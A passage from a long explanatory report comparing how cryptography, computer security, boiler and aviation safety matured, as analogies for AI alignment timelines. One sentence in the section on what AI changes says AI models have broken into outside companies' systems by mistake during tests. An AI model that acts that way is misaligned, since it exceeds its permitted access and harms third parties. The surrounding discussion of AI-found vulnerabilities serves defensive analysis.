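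| Connection standard that academics attacked before release | 42 years (TLS 1.3, 2018) | ML-KEM runs inside TLS 1.3 |
| Reliable practice, with a five-year record | 47 years (2023) | at least 33 years (2029 or later) |

Counting from Ellis's secret report would add six years to each figure in the middle column, and counting from RSA would subtract one. The shortest interval for public-key cryptography is 13 years, from the 1976 article to Lotus Notes. For lattices, counting from Regev's paper would subtract nine years from each figure, making the interval to ML-KEM 19 years.

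The second cycle was slower from founding to first standard and first wide use, although lattice researchers inherited the definitions, proof methods and competition format that their predecessors had to invent. A likely reason is that few people needed the result. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) recounts that in 2005 the National Security Agency (NSA) was still urging people to move from RSA to elliptic curves, which Shor's method can also break, and that it changed course only in 2015. Standards followed eight years after NIST asked for designs. The AES search took under five years, but its entrants were designing a well-understood type of cipher.

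Lattices could still meet the test for reliable practice sooner, in 33 years against 47, if they have a clean record by 2029. They would be 14 years faster, but on a problem whose rules others had already worked out. Miller's estimate of 30 to 40 years falls between the early and late milestones. If his end point is Kuhn's normal science, the estimate is too long, because cryptographers shared definitions and model solutions by 1993 at the latest, 17 years after the founding article.

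### The findings of 2026

HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme in a later NIST competition, had passed two rounds of expert review when Anthropic announced in July 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a better attack on it. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the model worked for about 60 hours, and that the estimated number of operations needed to break the HAWK-512 version fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸. An attack of that size is still impractical, but HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme 17 hours after the public announcement, according to the newsletter qtonicquantum, though they had known of the attack since June.

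Larger results followed on 30 November, when Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for problems on structured lattices, the family to which ML-KEM belongs. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, released its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day. Some of the panel had seen the work two weeks earlier. For a fixed number of lattice components, each of size *n*, the attack takes about *n*^(O(log *n*)) steps. Doubling *n* multiplies the work by only 2*n*² for an attack that takes *n*^(log₂ *n*) steps, whereas it squares the work for an exponential attack that takes 2ⁿ steps.

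ML-KEM instead keeps *n* at 256 and adds components for more security. CIRG estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against ML-KEM's smallest setting, many more than older attacks need. The panel expects improvements soon but does not know whether they will reach real systems. Other results in the same release strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum methods, combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, and building systems whose parts engineers can replace quickly. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, likewise sees no reason for ML-KEM users to change anything yet. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards, but it called for a fresh look at the community's projections.

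Some people had worried beforehand about the structure that makes these keys small. In June, The cr.yp.to blog (2026), by Daniel J. Bernstein, who helped design rival candidates, attacked a 2012 proof for structured LWE. He argued that no expert would now rely on the proof's starting assumption. Two of the proof's three authors sit on CIRG, so both sides have a stake in the dispute. The proof may be entirely correct and still give little assurance of security, which is close to what Koblitz and Menezes had said about proofs in general.

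The more urgent problem concerns older cryptography. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that US agencies announced on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting systems in current use, though with no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that both had found weaknesses unrelated to the lattice papers, and that these weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They have not published the details. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from the NSA's list of methods to be replaced that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Koblitz and Victor Miller independently proposed elliptic-curve cryptography in 1985, and NIST standardised the best-known 256-bit curve in 2000. The NSA still accepts RSA at larger key sizes, so Steven Bellovin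 of Columbia University concludes on SMBlog that the AI systems have probably made no progress on factoring.

If Valsorda is right, a method can withstand a quarter of a century of public attack and still lose its standing. People trust a cipher because others have tried and failed to break it, and that trust weakens when a new kind of attacker arrives. The 2023 date for reliable practice would then be in doubt, because TLS 1.3 connections commonly use 256-bit curves to agree on keys. One could move the date into the future and treat public-key cryptography as a censored case, like gene therapy.

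The field could cope with losing a scheme because, when the warning came, cryptographers had a tested replacement, a panel to assess new attacks and a plan for the changeover. But EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) had reported NIST's final timetable only five weeks before the NSA asked operators of national security systems to speed up immediately. Anthropic and OpenAI now intend to finish their own changeover in the first half of 2027. The replacement was ready partly by luck, since NIST had commissioned it to protect against quantum computers, not AI.

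## Computer security and why known methods went unused

Cryptography protects messages on their way between computers, while computer security protects the computers themselves. Researchers had worked out several of its main defences by 1975, but most commercial systems did not use them for decades. The field therefore helps to separate the time it takes to find a method that works from the time it takes people to use it, which a single figure for maturation time combines.

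### From the Ware report to the Orange Book

Early computers ran one person's job at a time, so a military computer centre could protect its secrets by locking the room and clearing the machine between jobs. That stopped working in the 1960s, when time-sharing let many people use one computer at once. Willis Ware outlined the problem for a conference in April 1967 and suggested how designers might deal with it (Ware, 1967, *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems*). That October, the Pentagon's research agency organised a task force on the subject (Ware, 1979, *Security Controls for Computer Systems*). Ware chaired it, and it reported in February 1970. The report stayed classified for nine years, but Ware says it "launched computer security" within the Department of Defense (Ware, 2000, *The Ware Report*).

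The task force had meant to recommend a research programme, but James Anderson (1972) recalls in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* that it found the problem too poorly understood to recommend as much as it had hoped. Anderson, a consultant, wrote a fuller plan for the US Air Force. Earlier precautions had mostly kept outsiders away from the machine, but Anderson was concerned with malicious users who have legitimate accounts and program the computer to get at other people's data.

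By this report's tests, Ware's 1967 paper is a good candidate for the first deliberate work. Anderson's report is the founding result, because within about a year other groups were designing systems around its central idea, the reference monitor.

### How the reference monitor and least privilege work

A reference monitor stands between programs and everything they might use. Suppose a user called Ruth runs a text editor on a shared machine.

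1. The editor asks to open a file.
2. The monitor intercepts the request and establishes that the editor is running for Ruth.
3. It looks up whether Ruth may use that file, and whether she may only read it or also change it.
4. It allows the request or refuses it.

Anderson required that the monitor be tamper-proof, check every request, and be small enough for people to analyse and test. Otherwise an attacker could alter it, bypass it or exploit a mistake in it. The operating systems of 1972 were far too large to meet the last requirement. They ran to more than 100,000 instructions, nearly all with unrestricted access to memory, so a mistake almost anywhere could expose everything. Anderson proposed moving the checks into a small core called the security kernel.

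In one of his examples of such a mistake, an operating system service copied small amounts of data between a user's memory and the system's own, but did not check the addresses properly. A user could have the service copy instructions they had written over part of the operating system, and take control when the machine ran them.

Least privilege, the principle that every program and user should have only the access the job requires, limits the damage from errors like this. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed it among eight design principles in their 1975 article *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Anderson had already asked for it in 1972, though not under that name. If the copying service had run with the user's own access rights, its attempt to write into the operating system would have failed even though its programmer had forgotten the check.

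Neither idea stops a Trojan horse, which Anderson's report also describes. A spy gives Ruth a useful text editor that secretly copies her files to a place where the spy can read them. The editor runs on Ruth's behalf, so the monitor lets it read whatever she may read. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE, a non-profit research company, addressed this in a mathematical model they began publishing in 1973. In their model, a program working at one level of secrecy may not read anything above that level or write anything below it. An editor that has opened Ruth's Secret file therefore cannot copy the contents into an unclassified one. UC Davis' *Early Computer Security Papers, Part I* lists their later account of the model, which applied it to the Multics operating system.

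In 1983 the Department of Defense turned these ideas into purchasing criteria known as the Orange Book. It graded systems from D, the lowest, up to A1, which required a formally verified design.

### Multics and the systems that followed it

Multics was a time-sharing system designed with security in mind from 1965. The Air Force wanted to use it in the Pentagon for people with different clearances, but the manufacturer, Honeywell, thought it was already secure enough and declined to improve it. Two Air Force officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, set out to show otherwise. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) reprints their 1974 evaluation with a commentary on what had happened since.

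Paul Karger and Roger Schell broke into the Multics operating system and planted a trap door, a hidden way past its protections, in the copy that Honeywell used for development. Honeywell then unknowingly delivered it to the Pentagon. The trap door was harmless as written, but changing one instruction would have made it dangerous. Although their report hinted at the trap door, nobody found it until about a year after publication, when it produced an odd error message during a security audit at General Motors. They concluded that Multics was more secure than its contemporaries and acceptable if all its users had security clearances, but that it would be safe for open use only if it were rebuilt around a security kernel.

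Honeywell, MIT, MITRE and the Air Force began rebuilding Multics, but in August 1976 the Air Force ordered its computer security work to stop. Karger and Schell describe the project as successful, cheap by military standards and popular with the agencies that would have used it. Honeywell still shipped the smaller improvements to every Multics customer, and in 1985 the improved system earned a B2, the third-highest grade in the Orange Book.

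In 2002 Karger and Schell judged that mainstream products were still less secure than Multics had been in the early 1970s. Multics could prevent data from being executed as instructions, which blocks a common form of attack. Intel's x86 processors offered a way to do the same, but many operating systems had only recently begun to use it. Newer systems were also harder to check. By a rough estimate, the example security module in the National Security Agency's hardened version of Linux was more than two and a half times the size of the entire 1973 Multics kernel.

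Schell had helped design GEMSOS, one of the A1 systems that the commentary recommends, so he was not a neutral judge of what the market had missed. But others had reached a similar view. Shapiro reports in *Extracting the Lessons of Multics* that Earl Boebert, another Multics veteran, used a conference keynote to complain about how little anyone had learned from the project. According to teaching slides from UC Riverside, though, Multics itself had about 54,000 lines of code, too many to verify formally.

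### Fifty years of memory errors

The copying flaw that Anderson described is a memory-safety error, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not. In a buffer overflow, a program might set aside room for 64 characters and then write 80, so that the last 16 overwrite whatever is stored next. In a use-after-free error, a program keeps using memory after releasing it, when another part of the program may be using it.

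*Buffer Overflows and History*, a 2008 post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, cites Anderson's report as proof that people understood overflows by 1972. The post attributes the slow response to secrecy, and argues that defences became standard only after a hacker known as Aleph One explained the technique openly in a 1996 article. Karger and Schell had similarly complained in their 1974 evaluation that when testers broke into a system, its managers suppressed the details.

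Openness didn't eliminate memory errors. *Memory Errors*, by van der Veen, dutt-Sharma and colleagues, still ranked them among the three most dangerous kinds of software error more than 25 years after attackers began exploiting them. Microsoft's *We need a safer systems programming language* (2019) traces about 70 percent of the security flaws it fixes and catalogues to memory safety problems, and says the proportion had barely changed over more than a decade of code review, training and automated checking. Chromium's *Memory safety* gives the same share for 912 serious flaws found since 2015 in the browser code on which Google Chrome is built. Half of those memory errors were use-after-free bugs.

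C and C++, the languages used to write most of this software, require programmers to manage memory themselves. Most other languages manage it automatically, but that often takes too much time and computing power for the core of an operating system. Rust, whose first stable version came out in 2015, avoids this overhead by checking most uses of memory before the program runs. Around 2019, the developers of Android, Google's phone operating system, began writing more of their new code in Rust and other memory-safe languages. Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022) and LWN's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* report the early results, and Google (2024) and Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, report later ones.

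| Year | Memory-safety flaws in Android | Share of all Android flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2022 | 85 | 35% |
| 2023 | slightly more than in 2022 | lower than in 2022 |
| 2024 | 36 (projected from 27 by September) | 24% |
| 2025 | – | under 20% |

The share fell partly because other kinds of flaws increased. The figures imply about 70 of them in 2019 and about 115 in 2024. But the total number of flaws still fell by roughly half, from about 290 to 150.

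Android achieved this without rewriting most of its old code. Programmers find and fix flaws as code ages, so most of the remaining ones are in recent code. If a flaw survives for λ years on average, the density of flaws in code of age *t* is

*D*(*t*) = *D*(0) × *e*^(−*t*/λ).

If flaws last two and a half years on average, as Google assumed in a simulation, five-year-old code has about 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. So once developers stop adding unsafe code, ordinary maintenance gradually reduces the number of old flaws.

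Google cautioned in its 2022 post that the correlation did not prove the new languages had caused the fall, and its engineers were also improving the old C and C++ code over the same years. Vander Stoep offers more direct evidence. Android had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in its C and C++. The Rust figure rests on a single flaw in fairly young code, so it could easily rise several-fold, but even with 50 times as many flaws, Rust would have about one-hundredth as many per million lines as C and C++.

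### A kernel with a proof

Researchers eventually used mathematical proof, not just testing, to check the kind of small core that Anderson had wanted. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues at NICTA, an Australian research institute, published *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, which describes a kernel with about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. They proved, with a computer checking each step, that the C code behaves only as a precise specification allows. The proof rules out buffer overflows and many other errors for every possible input, which testing cannot do.

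The proof took about 20 person-years, of which roughly 11 went on seL4 itself and the rest on tools and methods that others could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel took only about two. The team assumed that the compiler, assembly code, start-up code and hardware worked correctly. The specification could also have allowed something users would not want, although later proofs showed that it enforces important security properties.

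Anderson's third condition, a core small enough to check, thus got its most demanding test 37 years after he stated it. At seL4's rate, proving Android's 5 million lines of Rust correct would take more than 6,000 person-years, even if effort grew only in proportion to length. Engineers can instead run unverified programs on a small verified kernel that keeps them apart, but a flaw in a banking app can still expose everything the app is allowed to access.

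### Missing science or bad incentives

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist unrelated to the 1972 report, blamed incentives. He compared American banks, which had to refund a disputed cash machine withdrawal unless they could show that the customer was wrong, with British banks, which could usually leave the customer to prove the bank's mistake. The British banks grew careless, and fraud increased. Software companies had a similar problem. The first product to win a market tends to keep it, so companies released early and left security for later versions, while their customers bore the losses from break-ins. Buyers could not tell a secure product from an insecure one, so they would not pay extra for security.

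In a 2017 paper on security as a scientific pursuit, Cormac Herley and Paul van Oorschot argued that security researchers neglect lessons that other sciences learned long ago, such as testing claims against observation and keeping proofs about a model apart from evidence about the world. Researchers can show that a system is insecure by attacking it, but they can't show by observation that it is secure. This makes it hard to refute a claim that a certain precaution is essential, because a system that has gone without it for years might still be breached tomorrow. As a result, security advice accumulates and nobody can tell which parts of it matter.

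The history of Multics suggests that known methods went unused more because of incentives than because of missing science. The Air Force cancelled work that was going well, and system makers did not use a protection built into their own processors. By 2002 vendors were telling Karger and Schell that customers would not pay for high security, while customers said that nobody had offered it to them. Customers had no measurements of what they would gain from a system with a higher security grade, so the lack of evidence was in that sense one cause of the bad incentives. More science might have helped to resolve the disagreement between vendors and customers, though it would not have changed the Air Force's decision.

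Memory safety fits neither account neatly. Multics largely avoided buffer overflows because its language, PL/I, requires programmers to declare a maximum length for every piece of text. But until Rust, no widely usable language for fast, low-level code prevented the whole class of memory errors, so part of the delay came from waiting for technology. Android then adopted Rust quickly, under favourable conditions. Google both writes the code and pays to repair it, and it could count the flaws before and after the change. The safer code also took less work. Vander Stoep reports that changes in Rust spent about 25 percent less time in review than changes in C++, and that Android's developers had to undo medium-sized and large ones about a quarter as often.

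Alignment researchers could run into either obstacle. If a method makes a model slower or less useful, a developer that isn't harmed by the model's misbehaviour has a reason to leave it out. If nobody can measure how much a method reduces the risk, customers and regulators will find it hard to insist on it.

### What AI changes

AI systems now look for flaws on a scale that human experts cannot match. In the August 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, the model that later found the attack on HAWK, had discovered thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system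 known for its security, for 27 years. By the time of the announcement, developers had repaired fewer than 1 percent of the flaws the model had discovered.

It is harder to tell whether this makes computers safer, since attackers can use the same tools, and AI models have broken into outside companies' systems by mistake during tests. In a simplified version of an example from Ross Anderson's 2001 paper, a large program has a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours of searching to find on average. An attacker who searches for 1,000 hours can expect to find one. A defender who has searched for ten million hours will have found about 10,000, but the chance that the attacker's flaw is among them is only 1 percent.

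If AI makes both the attacker and the defender 100 times faster, the attacker finds about 100 flaws and the defender finds 63 percent of all the flaws in the program. The attacker then has about 37 that still work, far more than before. If AI makes them both 1,000 times faster, the defender finds practically all the flaws, and the attacker probably has none left that work. A moderate improvement in searching can therefore favour the attacker, while a very large one favours the defender.

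This holds only if the defender repairs flaws as fast as AI finds them, and the backlog in April suggests that repair is now the slower step. In *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, Arghire (2026) describes one month's repairs, including a critical flaw that let attackers run their own code without any action by the phone's owner. The 2019 figures imply about 290 flaws for that whole year, although the two counts may not cover the same components. A monthly total also cannot show whether the software got worse or people improved at finding flaws.

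For now, AI mostly speeds up the old routine of finding and patching flaws. That routine alone did not lower the share of Microsoft's vulnerabilities that are memory-safety errors, which stayed at about 70 percent. AI would do more for the field's maturity if it made prevention easier, for example by translating old C code into Rust or writing correctness proofs like those for the seL4 kernel.

### A censored case

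Multics earned its B2 grade 13 years after Anderson's 1972 report, and the seL4 team published its proof 37 years after the report. The field as a whole has not reached reliable practice. Written methods exist, and Android has more than five years of published results for one class of flaw, but a team that follows the best advice still cannot say how likely its system is to withstand an attack. Computer security is therefore a censored case, with a maturation time of at least 54 years counted from Anderson's report, the founding result, or 59 from Ware's paper.

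Computer security is not yet fully mature, even in what researchers know. They know how to prevent memory errors and how to build a small kernel that keeps programs apart, and much of the remaining delay in those areas is in putting the methods to use. But they still lack a way to measure how much security they have achieved overall.

Alignment methods may be adopted faster than security methods were. Security methods had to spread through thousands of companies and replace or outlast decades of old code, whereas only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI models, and they replace those models every few months. If one of these companies had a proven alignment method and a reason to use it, adoption could take far less time.

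## Safety engineering from boilers to aircraft

Safety engineers can measure their progress more easily than computer security researchers can, because they can count explosions, crashes and deaths. Some of these counts go back two centuries. They show how long it took to make dangerous machines dependable, and they give some evidence about what helped.

### High-pressure steam

James Watt's engines used steam at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch. Higher pressure would have given more power, but Watt opposed it because he thought boilers would explode. Soon after his patent expired in 1800, Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England built high-pressure engines.

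Software safety researcher Nancy Leveson describes what happened next in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (1992, reprinted in the IEEE's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* in 2021). Engineers quickly learned how steam behaves in a cylinder, but they knew little about how pressure builds up in a boiler or how corrosion affects the boiler. They added safety valves, and lead plugs that were supposed to melt if the boiler overheated. Explosions kept increasing, partly because designers misunderstood the cause and partly because they assumed operators would be careful. Many operators had little training, and owners could get more work out of an engine by overriding its safety devices. Engineers did not understand how boilers generate steam until well after 1850, when high-pressure engines had been in use for half a century.

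The US Commissioner of Patents counted 233 steamboat explosions between 1816 and 1848, which killed 2,562 people. One of the worst destroyed the *Helen McGregor* near Memphis in 1830 and killed about 60. The federal government then paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate, and historians consider this the first federal grant for scientific research. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes the experiments, which ran from 1831 to 1836 and included blowing up test boilers in a quarry. The researchers found that adding water to a very hot boiler lowered the pressure, which disproved the theory that the water turned instantly into steam at enormous pressure. They also disproved the common belief that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded. But the institute printed only 500 separate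 copies of its report, and few river engineers knew of it. In 1849, a government report reprinted long extracts, and 10,000 copies were printed.

### The laws of 1838 and 1852

In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. That year Congress passed the first federal safety law, which required two boiler inspections a year but gave inspectors no criteria. Their only pay was a $5 fee from each owner they inspected. According to the *Steamboat Act of 1852*, seven more explosions killed over 700 people in the eight months before Congress passed a stronger law. Under the new law, the government paid the inspectors, who licensed engineers and tested each boiler every year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. A weak boiler would leak or split but not explode, because water under pressure stores far less energy than steam.

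Most of the improvement in safety came before the second law, although historians have often described a failing industry that regulation rescued. Langlois and colleagues tested that account by comparing explosions with the distance people travelled. Averaging their yearly figures gives about 44 explosions per billion person-miles in 1825–29, 9 in 1847–51 and 2 in 1856–60. The public still saw deaths rise, because travel on the western rivers grew about 36-fold between 1825 and 1851. The figures imply about 30 deaths in 1825 and 150 in 1851.

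The 1838 law had no measurable effect. In the eight years after the 1852 law, explosions per mile averaged a little over a third of what the earlier trend predicted. New equipment may explain some of the drop. Most explosions happened at or near docks, because the pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat did, while the fires kept burning. Shortly before 1852, owners widely adopted a separate pump that kept working at the dock. Still, the drop fits a change in 1852 better than a change two or four years earlier or later, which suggests that the law mattered.

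### Inspectors, insurers and a written code

The law did not prevent the *Sultana* disaster. In April 1865, this Mississippi steamboat took on well over 2,000 people, mostly Union soldiers coming home from Confederate prisons. It had room for 376, according to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Sultana*, and the army was paying the captain for each man he carried. One boiler was leaking. According to *The Greatest Maritime Disaster in U.S. History*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), the captain had a thin patch riveted over the leak because replacing the boiler would have taken three or four days. Three of the four boilers burst near Memphis. Estimates of the death toll range from under 1,200 to 1,900.

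The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened the next year, following British examples. An insurer that must pay for explosions has a reason to prevent them, a reason software companies have mostly lacked. Fitch reports in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* that inspection used about half of the premiums. In the ten years to 1915, inspectors found 1.69 million defects, about 184,000 of them dangerous.

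Insurance covered only some boilers, and the others were getting bigger and running at higher pressure. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reports that Hartford counted 170 explosions in 1880, which killed 259 people and injured 555. Typical working pressure rose from 30 psi in 1850 to 80 psi in 1890, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*, and more than 2,000 boilers exploded in the 1880s.

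In 1905, boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain and 383 in the United States. Engineers in both countries had access to the same science, and Leveson attributes Britain's better record to the strict standards it had begun to enforce. One of the American explosions that year, at the Grover Shoe Factory in Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Massachusetts set up a board, which published boiler rules in 1908 (*ASME's 140 Years and Counting*). ASME's national code followed in 1915. Some manufacturers and railway managers had opposed it, but ASME reports that 49 of the 50 states eventually wrote parts of it into law.

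By 1996 boilers and pressure vessels were much safer. The National Board's *The Trend of Boiler/Pressure Vessel Incidents* (1997) counted 2,087 incidents in North America in 1996, many of them minor, with one injury for every 27 incidents, or about 77 injuries.

If 14 deaths a year is acceptable, Britain had reached reliable practice by about 1905. That was 105 years after Watt's patent expired and 74 years after the Franklin Institute began its experiments. The United States could not have met this report's test before 1920, five years after the national code and 89 years after the experiments began. Few people worked on the problem, though, on average perhaps 75 to 150 at a time by the person-year estimate in *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*

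### System safety

Early aircraft designers also learned by trial and error. They flew an aircraft until something went wrong, fixed the fault and flew it again, a routine that O'Reilly's *The History of System Safety* calls "fly-fix-fly". This worked best for low, slow aircraft and was unsuitable for developing nuclear weapons. Engineers at a 1946 aeronautical meeting in New York were already discussing how to analyse a design for hazards before anyone flew it, according to *The Evolution of System Safety* (2025). This approach became known as system safety.

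The Atlas missile showed why someone had to study the whole system. NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013) reports that four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos within 18 months of entering service. The Air Force had usually blamed pilots for its accidents, but it could not blame them for these explosions because the missiles had no pilots. Each designer was responsible for the reliability of one part, so problems between parts went unnoticed.

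The Air Force published a system safety specification in 1962, and the Department of Defense followed in 1969 with MIL-STD-882, a standard for all the services. Contractors had to look for hazards during design and rank them by severity. They were to remove each hazard by changing the design if they could, and otherwise use safety devices, warnings and special procedures. The field took 23 years to get from the 1946 meeting to a general written method.

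### How a fault tree works

A fault tree starts from an accident and works back to its possible causes. Ericson (1999) credits the technique to H. Watson and A. Mearns, who devised it at Bell Labs around 1961 to study the launch controls of the Minuteman nuclear missile. Boeing began applying it to the entire missile in 1964. Engineers needed to know how likely the system was to launch a missile by mistake before any such accident happened.

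Suppose a boiler has two relief valves, and either can release excess pressure by itself.

1. The analyst writes the accident at the top of the tree: the pressure rises too high and the boiler bursts.
2. This takes a pressure surge, a failure of the first valve and a failure of the second. An AND gate joins the three events, and the analyst multiplies their probabilities.
3. A valve fails if scale has jammed it or if a mechanic has set it wrongly. An OR gate joins these causes, and the analyst can add their probabilities because they are small. If they are 0.006 and 0.004, each valve fails one time in 100.
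4. Both valves then fail together one time in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01). With one surge every ten years, the boiler should burst about once in 100,000 years.

The multiplication in the last step is correct only if the valves fail independently. In practice the same dirty water may jam both, or the same mechanic may set both wrongly. Engineers call this common-cause failure. Let *p* be the chance that a valve fails, here 0.01, and let *β* be the share of its failures that come from a cause that disables both valves. If *β* is a tenth, then

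P(both fail) ≈ *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 = 0.001081,

or about one time in 925. The boiler should now burst about once in 9,250 years, almost eleven times as often as before. Adding a third valve would hardly help. If the valves were independent, all three would fail one time in a million, but with the shared cause they fail about one time in 1,000. The owner would do better to install a different type of valve and have a different mechanic set it.

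Leveson found the same mistake in aircraft software. Manufacturers had separate teams write versions of the same program, and the aircraft's computer used the result that most versions agreed on. They borrowed the idea from hardware, where duplicate parts wear out at random times. Software fails because of design errors, and experiments cast doubt on the assumption that separate teams make these errors independently.

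A fault tree can also mislead because it contains only the causes its author thought of. Its probabilities may be guesses, especially those for human error, and multiplying them can give an answer that looks more precise than it is.

### Reactors and Three Mile Island

Fault trees spread from missiles to nuclear power, chemical plants and drug manufacturing, according to IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis*. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, also known as WASH-1400, which used fault trees to estimate that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. A review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the general method in 1978 but concluded that the study greatly understated its uncertainty. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

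Two months later, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators had minutes to decide what to do, and the computer that printed the alarms fell hours behind. They thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted. The official inquiry, the Kemeny Commission, concluded that basic flaws in the system's design had led to the operators' errors and made them worse.

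American power reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years by the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. If the estimate in WASH-1400, the 1975 reactor safety study, was right, there was only about a 2.5 percent chance that a core would have melted by then. One accident cannot prove the estimate wrong, but it makes it more likely that the true risk was higher. WASH-1400 did better at ranking the dangers. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a very large pipe, but WASH-1400 found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk.

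The same type of valve had already stuck open in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the water. They did no serious harm because the reactor was running at low power. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors warned colleagues about the incident, but the warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island.

### The fall in airline deaths

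Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torra (2024) calculated the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight, counting deaths from deliberate attacks. The MIT News article *Study* gives their results by decade.

| Years | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

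Flying became about 39 times safer over the whole period, and the risk roughly halved every decade. Cirium's *Flying safer than ever*, a newer and separate count, reports one death per 27 million passengers in 2020–2024, compared with one per 12.9 million in 2010–2019. The newer period excludes the fatal crashes of 2025 and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people after software relying on one faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. Single years are a poor guide to the trend because deaths vary so much. MIT News reports 12 in 2017 and 473 in 2018.

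Barnett suggests that the causes include collision-avoidance equipment, better training, and the work of bodies such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, though he does not claim to have measured their separate effects. A crash in December 1974 shows how they work together. A TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood a controller's clearance and descended too early. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's. The FAA ordered large airliners to carry an alarm that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential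 system through which crews could report their own mistakes, so that all airlines could learn from one airline's near miss.

These methods are public, but countries have not benefited equally. In 2018–2022 the death risk per boarding was 36.5 times as high in the least safe group of countries as in the safest. In an earlier study, Barnett estimated that flying in higher-risk countries was about as risky as it had been in the safest countries 40 to 50 years before.

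The steady improvement also makes it hard to say when airline safety matured. If the acceptable rate is one death per million boardings, the world reached it in 1988–1997, at least 42 years after the 1946 meeting. If the rate is one per ten million, the world reached it in 2018–2022, at least 72 years after the meeting.

### Whether safety engineers learn mainly from accidents

Most of the reforms in this history followed a disaster, including both steamboat laws, the Massachusetts boiler rules and the airliner alarms. But the accidents often supplied more political will than knowledge. Watt had warned about high-pressure boilers before they were common. Thousands of people then died in explosions while engineers kept believing false theories about the cause, and it took planned experiments to disprove them. The insurers' inspectors learned mostly from cracks and corrosion that had not yet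 hurt anyone, and airlines used their reporting system to learn from pilots' mistakes in the same way. Leveson considers trial and error a valid but very slow way to build engineering knowledge.

Nuclear weapons engineers had to analyze possible failures before they happened. No Minuteman missile has ever launched by mistake. Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* reports a few false alarms in nuclear command systems over 50 years but no losses, and mostly credits very conservative engineering. Luck may also have helped, since it is impossible to tell from a record without accidents how close the system came to one.

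Conservative engineering means accepting limits on a design. When Ontario Hydro computerised the emergency shutdown of a Canadian nuclear plant, its engineers wrote only about 6,000 lines of very plain code, kept hardware backups and checked the program mathematically. The British equivalent at Sizewell B had about 100,000 lines, which Leveson considered too many for such checks. The Canadian system's simplicity let engineers analyse it before anyone relied on it. AI developers cannot analyse today's neural networks this way, so alignment researchers may have to learn more from failures than the missile engineers did.

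## Molecular biology from the double helix to the first drugs

Molecular biology produced its first drug 44 years after the field was named. Boiler makers and airlines had products from the start, and engineers could learn when those products failed. Molecular biologists spent decades learning how genes work before anyone could make anything with that knowledge. A few new laboratory tools then led to a medicine within nine years.

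### From a name to a code

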